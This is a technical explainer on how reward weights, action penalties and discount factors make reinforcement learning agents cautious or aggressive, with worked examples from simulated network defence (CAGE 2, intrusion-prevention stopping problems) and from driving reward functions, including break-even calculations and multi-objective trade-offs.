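# How reward weights, action penalties and discount factors make reinforcement learning agents cautious or aggressive

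## How reward settings make an agent cautious or aggressive

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that increase its reward. Engineers have applied the method to robots, traffic control and power systems. Over the last five years it has also become the main method in research on autonomous cyber defence, according to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of one network-defence simulator. The audit reports no known defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning, so evidence about such agents comes almost entirely from simulation.

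The designer of an agent chooses how many points it loses for a breached server, how many it loses for taking a machine offline to repair it, and how much an outcome a hundred steps away counts compared with one on the next step. A larger repair penalty tends to make the trained agent leave machines alone, while a larger breach penalty tends to make it repair them on weaker evidence. People call the results cautious or aggressive, but "cautious" can mean reluctant to take machines offline or reluctant to risk a breach, and a designer who asks for one can easily get less of the other.

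### States, policies and returns

A state is the condition of the environment at a given step. For a network defender, it includes which machines an attacker controls, though the defender usually sees only alerts and has to infer the rest. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns in training for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish.

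Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), so a penalty of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead at which outcomes still count significantly.

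| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Value now of a reward of 1 that is 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight. The horizon is measured in steps, not time. With γ at 0.99 it is 100 steps, which is about an hour and forty minutes for an agent that acts once a minute but less than two minutes for one that acts once a second.

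Raising γ makes an agent more far-sighted, but can make it reckless before making it careful. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives nothing, then 50, then −50. With γ at 0.2, the right branch is worth only 8, so the agent goes left. At 0.5, the loss counts half as much as the gain because it arrives a step later. The right branch is then worth 12.5, so the agent goes right and takes the loss. At 0.9, the loss counts nearly as much as the gain, so the right branch is worth only 4.5 and the agent goes left again.

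### Several aims in one number

A network defender has at least two aims, to keep intruders out and to keep machines available to the people who work on them. Each aim can have its own reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the designer multiplies each objective's reward by a weight and adds the results:

r = w₁ × (reward for objective 1) + w₂ × (reward for objective 2) + …

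*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the textbook form, in which the weights are never negative and sum to 1. Designers often use weights that don't sum to 1. This does no harm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the ratios between weights matter.

Suppose a team has three trained defenders to choose from. Per episode, defender A loses 5 points to intrusions and 40 to downtime, B loses 12 and 15, and C loses 20 and 20. B loses less than C on both counts, so no positive weights could make C the best choice. A loses less than B to intrusions but more to downtime, so both belong to the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. With equal weights, B is the better choice because it loses 27 points in total and A loses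 45. If intrusions count three times as much, B is still better, with a loss of 51 against 55 for A. If they count four times as much, the choice switches to A, which loses 60 against 63 for B.

Jumps like this one make weights hard to set by intuition. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write that engineers usually assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, then adjust the numbers and retrain until its behaviour seems acceptable. They call this process semi-blind because engineers see only the policies produced by the weights they tried, and other weights might produce a much better one. In their example of a power system, doubling the reward for power output need not double the output. They also object that the process leaves engineers to make trade-offs that others should make, such as the government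 responsible for a reservoir. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, similarly object that in network defence the weighted sum fixes the trade-off before training begins, so the people who later use the agent cannot change it.

### The CAGE 2 network

Much of the research on these questions uses one simulator, built for a public competition called CAGE Challenge 2. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, who work at the defence research group behind it, describe a small network that supports a factory. It has 13 machines in three subnets:

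- a user subnet with five ordinary computers (user hosts);
- an enterprise subnet with three servers, plus the machine from which the defender works;
- an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

An attacker starts each episode with full control ("root access") of one user host, and the defender can never remove it from that host. To spread, the attacker has to find the machines on a subnet, find the services running on one of them, exploit a weakness, and then escalate its access to root. Once it has root access on the operational server, it can disrupt operations. The simulator comes with three scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the network and tries to take every machine in a subnet before moving on. Sleep does nothing.

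The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step, most of them the same few operations aimed at different machines. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, or set up a decoy service to waste the attacker's time. It can also evict an intruder with Remove or Restore. Remove has no penalty, but it only works if the intruder has not yet gained root. Restore works on any intruder because it rebuilds the machine from a clean image, but it has a penalty and interrupts whatever the machine was doing. Even a defender that aims to intervene as little as possible therefore has a reason to act before the attacker gains root.

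The reward at each step is the sum of these penalties:

| What happens in the step | Reward | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has root on a user host or operational host | −0.1 for each | Weight on an outcome |
| The attacker has root on an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 for each | Weight on an outcome |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 | Weight on an outcome |
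| The defender uses Restore | −1 | Action penalty |

The user host where the attacker starts carries no penalty. If the attacker holds two other user hosts and one enterprise server while the defender restores a machine, the step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The best possible score for an episode is 0.

The weights on outcomes depend on the condition of the network, but the action penalty applies whenever the agent restores a machine, and it is the same for a thoroughly infected server as for a clean laptop. The penalty stands in for the interruption to users, which the CAGE 2 reward does not otherwise count. O'Driscoll and colleagues measured this interruption more directly in their own version of the game by adding a reward for the services that simulated users can still reach, so a Restore that shuts down services also reduces that reward.

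Putting everything on one scale also fixes how much each event counts relative to the others. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that in CAGE 2, one Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of a compromised user host or one step of a compromised enterprise server, and one disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as ten Restores. They regard such equivalences as potentially arbitrary, and a real company might not accept them.

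Anyone judging another team's agent should read the reward in the code as well as in the documentation. CAGE 4, a later and larger challenge in the series, scores lost work and unreachable services directly. Its simulator also deducts a point from the defending team for every Restore, and *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* found that the reward tables in the project's README omit this deduction.

### Restraint and loss avoidance

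A defender that relies on alerts can intervene unnecessarily, rebuilding a clean machine and cutting off its users, or fail to intervene and leave a real intruder in place. Both errors can occur because some alerts flag innocent activity and some attacks raise no alert. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond CAGE* that simulated ordinary users cause the false alarms in CAGE 2.

Restraint means taking few interventions with significant downsides. It guards against harmful interventions, but it tends to let more real attacks through unless the agent also gets better at telling them from false alarms. Loss avoidance means giving up some average return to make severe losses rarer or smaller. Depending on the situation, this can mean either acting or holding back. On a network under attack, it usually means acting early. For an agent that manages a database, where a botched failover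 could destroy records, it may mean not intervening.

CAGE 2 includes a sensible test of restraint, in which the defender faces an idle attacker. Kiely and colleagues report that almost all the submitted agents scored exactly 0, which is full marks and means they never used Restore when there was nothing to fight. However, a program that never acts would also score 0.

The competition's organisers also ran such a program against the active attackers. Wolk and colleagues reprint the scores, together with those of a simple rule that responds only with Restore and of an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

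| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | −218.65 | −1134.03 | −39.31 | −972.43 |
| Restore rule | −58.33 | −184.34 | −44.29 | −192.63 |
| Trained with PPO | −8.75 | −30.19 | −7.31 | −22.21 |

Over 100 steps against B-line, the passive defender lost more than 1,100 points, or more than 11 a step. Compromised machines alone cannot account for a loss that large on this network, so the attacker must have been disrupting the operational server on most steps. A defender that picked its actions at random lost 726.92 points, which is still a heavy loss but much smaller than the passive defender's.

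Against Meander, the 30-step scores show the opposite, with the passive defender scoring −39.31 and the Restore rule −44.29. Meander is slow and presumably had little time to reach the operational server in 30 steps, so the penalties for restoring outweighed the damage it prevented. By step 100, the passive defender had lost five times as much as the rule. Someone who tested only short episodes, or trained with a γ that gave little weight to anything beyond the first few dozen steps, could conclude that inaction was the better policy.

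A good average return also doesn't mean that an agent avoids large losses. A policy that loses 10 points in every episode has the same average return as one that loses 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, so standard training has no reason to favour either. Most people responsible for a network would have a preference. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) attributes the difference to when preferences enter the calculation. A designer can score each step and add up the scores, or judge each complete episode and average the judgements, but only judging complete episodes can express a dislike of rare, very bad ones. A heavier penalty for disruption makes disruption less attractive, but the agent remains neutral between a steady small loss and a rare large one with the same average.

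Conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst few per cent of cases, is one measure of the bad tail. Bates and colleagues used it on CAGE 2, with the worst 5% of cases. They found that defenders trained on a simpler reward restored machines less often than those trained on the standard reward, and had fewer compromised machines on average but more in the worst cases.

### The order of work

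The choices depend on one another, and some orders save more rework than others.

1. Set the weights on outcomes, because the other numbers take their meaning from them. A charge of 1 for a Restore is steep if a breached server costs 0.1 and trivial if it costs 100.
2. Price the actions. A charge makes sense for side effects that the outcomes leave out. If the reward already counts downtime in full, a further charge for restoring bills the same harm twice.
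3. Choose γ, then look at the weights and prices again. A user host that stays compromised for good costs 1 point in discounted terms at γ = 0.9 and 10 points at γ = 0.99, while an immediate Restore costs 1 in both cases.
4. Decide whether a weighted sum is the right form at all. If some outcome is unacceptable at any price, or the worst episodes matter more than the average one, the design may need a hard limit or a measure of risk.
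5. Train, and train more than once. Agents with identical settings can differ because of random variation in training, which is why Bates and colleagues ran 25 separate trainings for each reward function they compared.
6. Check what the trained agents do, counting interventions and severe losses separately. The return is a poor check on its own, since it comes from the same weights, prices and discount factor that the designer is trying to judge.

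## Setting the weights from break-even points

Before training an agent, a designer can work out how much risk the reward function will lead it to accept. The designer compares two actions, such as responding and waiting, by working out what each scores with and without an attack. The break-even point is the probability of attack at which their average scores are equal. An agent that maximises its return should respond rather than wait only when an attack is more likely than that. If the break-even point looks wrong to the people who run the network, the weights need changing.

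### A single decision

Suppose a defender has to decide whether to contain a suspicious machine by cutting it off from the network. Containing a machine that is under attack is a true positive (TP), and containing a clean one is a false positive (FP). Leaving a clean machine alone is a true negative (TN), and leaving an attacked one alone is a false negative (FN). If p is the probability of an attack given the evidence so far, the average rewards are:

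contain: p × R_TP + (1 − p) × R_FP

wait: p × R_FN + (1 − p) × R_TN

Containing is better when p × (R_TP − R_FN) is greater than (1 − p) × (R_TN − R_FP), which rearranges to:

p > (R_TN − R_FP) / [(R_TN − R_FP) + (R_TP − R_FN)]

The difference R_TN − R_FP is the cost of a false alarm, compared with leaving the clean machine alone. The difference R_TP − R_FN is the cost of a miss, compared with catching the attack. The break-even point is therefore the cost of a false alarm as a share of the two costs together. Here are two invented sets of weights:

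| | Favours detection | Avoids false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | +1 | +1 |
| True negative | +1 | +1 |
| False positive | −1 | −5 |
| False negative | −5 | −1 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of a miss | 6 | 2 |
| Break-even point | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At a 40% chance of attack, the first agent should contain the machine and the second should wait. All four rewards affect the break-even point, including the ones for correct decisions. If the designer of the first agent raised the reward for a true negative from 1 to 5, the break-even point would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the same as if the penalty for a false positive had gone from 1 to 5.

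Designers can also use the rule in reverse, to set the penalties from a break-even probability. If the operators would accept taking a server offline at a 20% chance of attack but no lower, the penalty for a miss has to be four times the penalty for a false alarm.

Different break-even points don't always produce different behaviour. Suppose 1% of machines are under attack, and a detector raises an alert on 90% of attacked machines and 5% of clean ones. One alert brings the probability of attack to 15%, and a second, independent alert brings it to 77%. Both agents in the table should ignore the first alert and act on the second. Their different weights matter only when the probability of attack is between 25% and 75%.

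Many actions carry the same penalty whether or not there is an attack. If the penalty is c and the action prevents a loss of L, the break-even point is c/L. In CAGE 2, the penalty for Restore is 1 point. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step an intruder has root access on a user host, so if the intruder would otherwise stay for 20 steps, the loss is 2 points and the break-even point is 50%. On an enterprise server, the loss is 20 points and the break-even point is 5%. With fewer than ten steps left, restoring a user host would not be worthwhile even if the agent were certain it was compromised. These figures ignore the chance that the intruder spreads, which would lower them, and discounting, which would raise them.

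A system that always knows whether it is under attack must still compare the costs of its responses. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) analyses such a system, which can wait, defend or reset. The best response to an attack is the one with the lowest average cost per step, and for some costs that is waiting.

### When waiting changes what comes next

The one-step rule assumes that the future is worth the same whichever action the agent takes. In intrusion response it often isn't, because waiting brings more evidence and some responses shut down the service for good.

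Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, study a defender whose only response is to block all outside access to an organisation's network. Blocking ends any intrusion but also ends service to clients. The defender earns 10 points for each step of service and loses 100 for each step with an intruder inside. Blocking earns 100 points during an intrusion and loses 100 if there is none. Waiting therefore scores 10 − 100 = −90 during an intrusion, which is 190 less than blocking, and 10 when there is none, which is 110 more than blocking. The one-step rule gives a break-even point of 110/(110 + 190), or 0.367.

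Their exact condition contains the same numbers, plus terms for the value of what happens after waiting. In their worked example, an intrusion begins with probability 0.2 at each quiet step, and the exact threshold is 0.357. This differs slightly from the break-even point because it accounts for the next step. If b is the current probability of an intrusion, blocking now scores 200b − 100 on average. Waiting scores 10 − 100b, and the probability of an intrusion then rises to 0.2 + 0.8b, so blocking on the next step scores 160b − 60. Waiting and then blocking therefore scores 60b − 50 in total, which equals the score for blocking now when b = 50/140 = 0.357. In other settings, the correction can be larger, and it can raise the threshold if one more step would bring much clearer evidence.

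Hammar and Stadler prove that an optimal policy for this problem is to block as soon as the probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed threshold. Their trained agents could observe only running totals of alerts and login attempts, not this probability. The researchers simulated these totals from measurements of an emulated network. The agents learned to block with high probability once the total passed about 130 alerts. For comparison, a rule that blocked at the first alert acted too early in 80% of episodes.

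The agent trained against a noisy attacker waited for more alerts than the one trained against a stealthy attacker, even though both had the same rewards. The rewards determine how probable an intrusion must be before blocking is worthwhile, and the attacker and detector determine how many alerts it takes to reach that probability. A team that copies an alert threshold from another network may therefore end up with a different break-even point.

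A second model, in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), gives the defender up to three responses in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block addresses flagged by the intrusion detector, and block everyone. If higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, there is an optimal policy with a separate threshold for each response. The last response, which is the most disruptive, has the highest threshold or ties for it.

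The one-step rule reverses this order. With the paper's rewards, it gives break-even points of 0.13 for the first response and 0.06 for the last, because the last response earns the most when there is an intrusion. But the last response also blocks everyone, which ends a service that earns one point per step. Intrusions begin with probability 0.01 per step in this model, so blocking everyone by mistake loses about a hundred points of future service. When an action is hard to reverse, the one-step rule needs to count this kind of future loss as part of the loss from a false alarm.

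Over five training runs for each type of attacker, the learned policies stopped nearly all intrusions and seldom used up their responses before an intrusion began. But the attackers followed fixed scripts, and the agents learned only when to take the next response, not which one to take. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) extends the work to attackers that adapt.

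### Scoring whole episodes

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare the returns of whole episodes to work out how reliable an agent must be before it should operate at all. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and studied ten of them in detail, often writing to the authors for missing settings.

Knox and colleagues' simpler test checks whether a reward function matches people's preference orderings. People find it hard to score an episode, but they can often say which of two episodes is better. A reward function that reverses that ranking is flawed. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, assuming everyone would prefer the parked car.

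Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That function gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, the crash earned about 501 points, nearly all of them for the first 500 metres, while the parked car earned 0.

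For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. This is the break-even point for a gamble between success and a crash, with staying parked as the safe alternative. If G is the return without discounting, it is the probability of success p at which:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections where the car's view may be blocked. The car lost 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covered 0.02 km in 4 seconds and that a car that stayed parked did so until a 20-second time limit.

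| Episode | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 10 steps × −0.01, then −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |
| Crosses safely | 20 steps × −0.01, then +1 | 0.8 |

The indifference point is p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Driving therefore has a higher average return than staying parked even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. At the indifference point, the car makes about 0.835/0.165 = 5.06 safe crossings per crash. Counting the crossing that ends in the crash as half a crossing, and at 0.02 km per crossing, the car has one collision every 0.11 km.

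The other reward function, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine, and its indifference point was one collision every 1.02 km. (The crash return printed in the appendix, −515.71, does not fit this result. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash rates for American drivers. They took the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for those over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest one, driving would still be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The comparison implies that the teenagers crash about once every 2,000 km. Requiring a car at the intersection to match that rate would take a collision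 penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

These results describe nine reward functions from research papers published between 2017 and 2020, so they aren't evidence about the cars now on the road. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Light crash penalties can be useful in practice, because an agent that crashes constantly early in training may learn from a heavy penalty never to move, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final weight should still reflect the risk that people are willing to accept.

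Researchers have since turned the test of orderings into a score for how closely a reward function matches people's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) assesses the reward function and the discount factor together, since both affect the ordering. It also covers gambles, such as a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash. With the intersection reward, that gamble has an average return of −0.29, so it ranks above staying parked.

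A score like this needs plenty of data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 preferences from an AI judge of driving to test whether the score predicted which trained agents that judge would prefer. The score became reliable only above a certain number of preferences. A few correct orderings are weak evidence that a reward function is sound, although one clear mistake is enough to show that it is flawed.

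### Where the prices come from

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, the cycle of training and adjusting that Hayes and colleagues call semi-blind. Knox and colleagues warn that this can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Designers usually keep the trial runs short and then train the final agent for longer. A penalty that seemed strong enough in the short runs may have worked only because the agent had not yet learned to maximize the reward.

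They accept adjustment by trial and error when the designer adds temporary hints to speed up learning and keeps them separate from the real reward, or when the designer learns something about the task by watching an agent. For example, if a defender keeps restoring the payroll server on payday, the team may realise that it never counted the cost of late wages. Adding that cost to the reward is different from raising the Restore penalty until the restarts stop.

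Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money instead of using arbitrary weights. The reward would then be the expected change in net profit for everyone affected, and the designer could add up the parts without weights. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. For example, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

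Suppose rebuilding a file server stops 40 people from working for half an hour. At $50 an hour each, that costs $1,000. If an intruder left on the server would do $20,000 of damage on average, the break-even point is a 5% chance that an intruder is there. Someone who finds 5% too low can dispute the $20,000, which is easier than disputing a weight with no units.

Some harms are hard to convert into reward weights, though. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking the law. The penalties can include fines, prison and time lost in court, with no obvious way to convert one into another, and there are further costs for the police and courts. Passenger comfort is hard even to define. Measuring average progress towards the destination misses differences that matter to passengers. A taxi that always stops halfway makes as much progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels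 the rest before setting off, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

People also disagree about the prices. The interests at stake in a self-driving car include those of passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and people who live along the road, and the right balance may differ by region. In a hospital, the security team and the ward staff might value an hour without patient records very differently. Converting their valuations to dollars makes the disagreement visible but doesn't settle it. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects.

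If two groups disagree about the figures, a designer can still make progress by calculating the break-even point from each group's figures. If the break-even points are 5% and 10%, and the estimated probability of attack rarely falls between them, the dispute hardly affects what the agent should do. If they are 5% and 60%, someone with authority over both groups needs to settle on figures before training starts.

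### Do trained agents follow the rule?

In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026), Sahay, Eapen and colleagues trained an agent to contain or allow network traffic, one five-minute window at a time, under four reward profiles. They used about 12,000 records from a public security dataset and 300,000 from their own simulated attacks. The traffic was recorded in advance, so containing one window could not change the next, and the one-step rule should apply directly.

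A higher break-even point should reduce recall, the share of attacks the agent catches. It should normally increase precision, the share of its containments that hit a real attack. Profile B's precision on the public data, given below, is calculated from its recall and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Reward profile | Recall, public data | Precision, public data | Recall, simulated data | Precision, simulated data |
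|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heavier penalty for misses | about 0.85 | about 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.636 |
| B: heavier penalty for false alarms, large reward for true negatives | 0.873 | about 0.85 | 0.495 | 0.976 |
| C: moderate penalties for both | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.645 |
| D: similar to C, with random noise added | about 0.82 | about 0.82 | 0.696 | 0.926 |

On the simulated data, profile B behaved as the rule predicts, missing half the attacks but raising very few false alarms. On the public data, it had the highest recall of the four profiles. Sahay and colleagues attribute its good results there to the heavy penalty for false alarms, which they say let the agent identify attacks with high confidence. That could explain high precision, but not why the agent caught more attacks.

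Profile B's break-even point may have been lower than its description suggests. The paper describes the profiles in words, without reward values, so nobody can calculate their break-even points from it. A profile with +10 for a true positive, +2 for a true negative, −5 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative would fit the description of B, yet its break-even point is only 0.39. But if B had the same rewards in both experiments, a low break-even point cannot explain why the agent acted so rarely on the simulated data.

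Random variation in training is a more likely explanation. Profile D's noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If the rest of its reward was close to profile C's, the two agents should have behaved alike, but on the simulated data one caught 70% of attacks and the other nearly all of them. The gap between A and B on the public data is much smaller, at about two percentage points. The paper reports no repeat training runs with different random seeds, so it is unknown how much any of these figures would vary between runs.

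The public dataset was also small. Grouping its 12,000 records into five-minute windows left fewer decisions to learn from, and the agent trained on earlier traffic than it was tested on. Its results varied a lot between test periods. Profile B's average regret, the points it lost per decision compared with a perfect defender, was 2.59, with a standard deviation of 3.06. If most windows were either obviously harmless or obviously malicious, few would have fallen between the profiles' break-even points, and chance would account for most of the differences between profiles.

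The public-data result is therefore weak evidence against the rule, and the simulated result is only modest evidence for it. A proper test would require publishing all sixteen reward values and training each profile many times, as Bates and colleagues did.

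## How behaviour changes as the weights change

A designer may want to adjust a finished set of weights, for example to make a defender slightly less disruptive. A small change in a weight often has no effect on the best policy, but once the weight passes a certain value, a different policy becomes best and the behaviour changes abruptly.

### Why behaviour jumps

Of the two earlier defenders, A has fewer intrusions and B has less downtime. If intrusions have weight w and downtime has weight 1, A loses 5w + 40 points per episode and B loses 12w + 15. B is better until w reaches 25/7, or about 3.57, and A is better above that. Both lose about 57.9 points at the switching point, so the best available score changes gradually as w rises past it, but the better defender's downtime jumps from 15 to 40.

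The same reasoning applies to any number of policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) explains that each policy's total, plotted against the weight, is a straight line, and the highest line at each weight gives the best total. With a finite number of states and actions, every weighted sum has an optimal policy that is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state). There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the range of weights divides into intervals with one best policy in each.

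Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, a mathematical study prompted by the training of language models, proves a more general version. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of acting optimally changes by at most ε/(1−γ). With γ at 0.99, changing every reward by up to 0.01 moves that value by at most 1 point. The optimal policy can still change abruptly, because where two actions tie, even a tiny change in reward can make either one the only best choice. Xu also shows that an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, makes the policy change gradually, but the agent then sometimes takes the worse action. PPO often includes a small entropy bonus, so trained agents may switch less sharply than optimal policies do.

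A small change in the environment can also abruptly change the best policy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a treadmill, where a slight increase in the treadmill's speed changes the best policy only if the agent is barely faster than the treadmill. Similarly, if a defender's weights are close to a switching point, a slightly different attacker could change which policy is best.

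### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a team is choosing among three defenders, scored on security and availability. A strict one scores (10, 0), a lenient one scores (0, 10), and a compromise scores (4, 4). If security has weight w and availability has weight 1 − w, the strict defender's total is 10w, the lenient one's is 10(1 − w), and the compromise's is always 4. Either the strict or the lenient defender always totals at least 5, so no weights make the compromise best. As w passes 0.5, the best choice switches from the lenient defender to the strict one. A compromise that scored (6, 6) would be best for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

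On a graph of security against availability, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes. Maximising a weighted sum finds only policies on the convex part of the Pareto front, where it bulges outwards, so it misses any policy in a dent. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) traces this result to *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997, in *Structural Optimization*). *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) had already argued against relying on weighted sums in reinforcement learning.

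The Chebyshev rule can select the compromise. For each objective, it multiplies a policy's shortfall from an ideal point, here (10, 10), by that objective's weight. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for each extreme and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the compromise. The rule picks the compromise when w is between 0.375 and 0.625. Behaviour still jumps at those two values, but the jumps are smaller. Constraints and priority orders, covered in a later section, can also produce such a policy.

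Van Moffaert and colleagues compared the weighted sum with the Chebyshev rule on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it collects. The quickest routes to the game's ten treasures form a Pareto front that bends inwards. Across 11 weightings, the weighted sum found only two of these ten policies, while the Chebyshev rule found eight. Under the weighted sum, seven neighbouring weightings produced one policy and the remaining four produced the other.

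In the second game, a car had to escape from a valley quickly, with few accelerations and reversals. When the weight on time was below 0.2, the agents used the engine sparingly, but neither rule produced a car that escaped within the 500-step limit.

The Chebyshev rule's advantage has not been consistent. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) reports a similar comparison on a version of Deep Sea Treasure. The weighted sum again found two of the ten policies, but the Chebyshev rule found only three. In another game, with three objectives, Shah and Jeewa trained agents on 64 weightings. The weighted sum yielded at most 14 distinct policies and the Chebyshev rule at most 11.

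Chebyshev shortfalls are also awkward to train on because they don't add up over time. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the ideal point is (3, 3), and an agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next. Its total reaches the ideal, yet each step has a shortfall when scored alone, so a designer can't just apply the formula to each step's reward. *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns* (Malerba and Mannion, 2021) deals with this by showing the agent its running total on each objective and rewarding it for the change in the overall score.

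Randomising between policies also gets around the dent. A team that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the strict and lenient defenders gets (5, 5) on average, which beats the compromise on both objectives. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that when policies may randomise, the achievable average returns form a convex shape with deterministic policies at its corners, so the front has no dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that an agent can reach any point on the edge between two neighbouring corners by randomising in a single state. But training on a weighted sum never favours a point partway along an edge over both corners, because at the one weighting where a mixture is optimal, the corners are equally good.

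The coin toss also leaves every episode at one extreme. If people judge an episode by whichever objective scores lower, every coin-toss episode scores 0 and the compromise scores 4. Someone who cares about avoiding losses may well prefer the compromise, even though the coin toss has better averages.

### A sweep on a simulated network

The jumps in behaviour are large because there are only three policies to choose from. A network has far more states and possible policies, so neighbouring policies on the front may differ very little. In 2024, O'Driscoll and colleagues tested how a defender's behaviour changes across a full range of weights.

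The researchers enlarged the CAGE 2 network to nine user hosts and six enterprise servers and ran 512-step episodes against the Meander attacker, because the original game was too easy for their agents. They scored network defence with the standard CAGE 2 penalties, and user access by counting the ports that simulated users could reach on randomly selected machines. They trained a PPO agent for each of 11 weightings of these two objectives, in steps of 0.1, and evaluated each policy over 1,000 episodes.

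The paper's appendix lists 11 pairs of average scores, apparently in order of weighting:

| Weight on user access | Network defence | User access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

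O'Driscoll and colleagues describe three regions as the weight on access increases. Up to a weight of 0.2, the policies perform much alike. From 0.3 to 0.6, the trade-off is roughly linear, and users gain a lot of access for a small loss of defence. Above 0.6, defence falls sharply for little further gain in access. Between 0 and 0.6, the policies lose about 0.2 defence points for each point of access gained, but between 0.6 and 1 they lose about 5. In an example episode with all the weight on access, the attacker disrupted the operational server.

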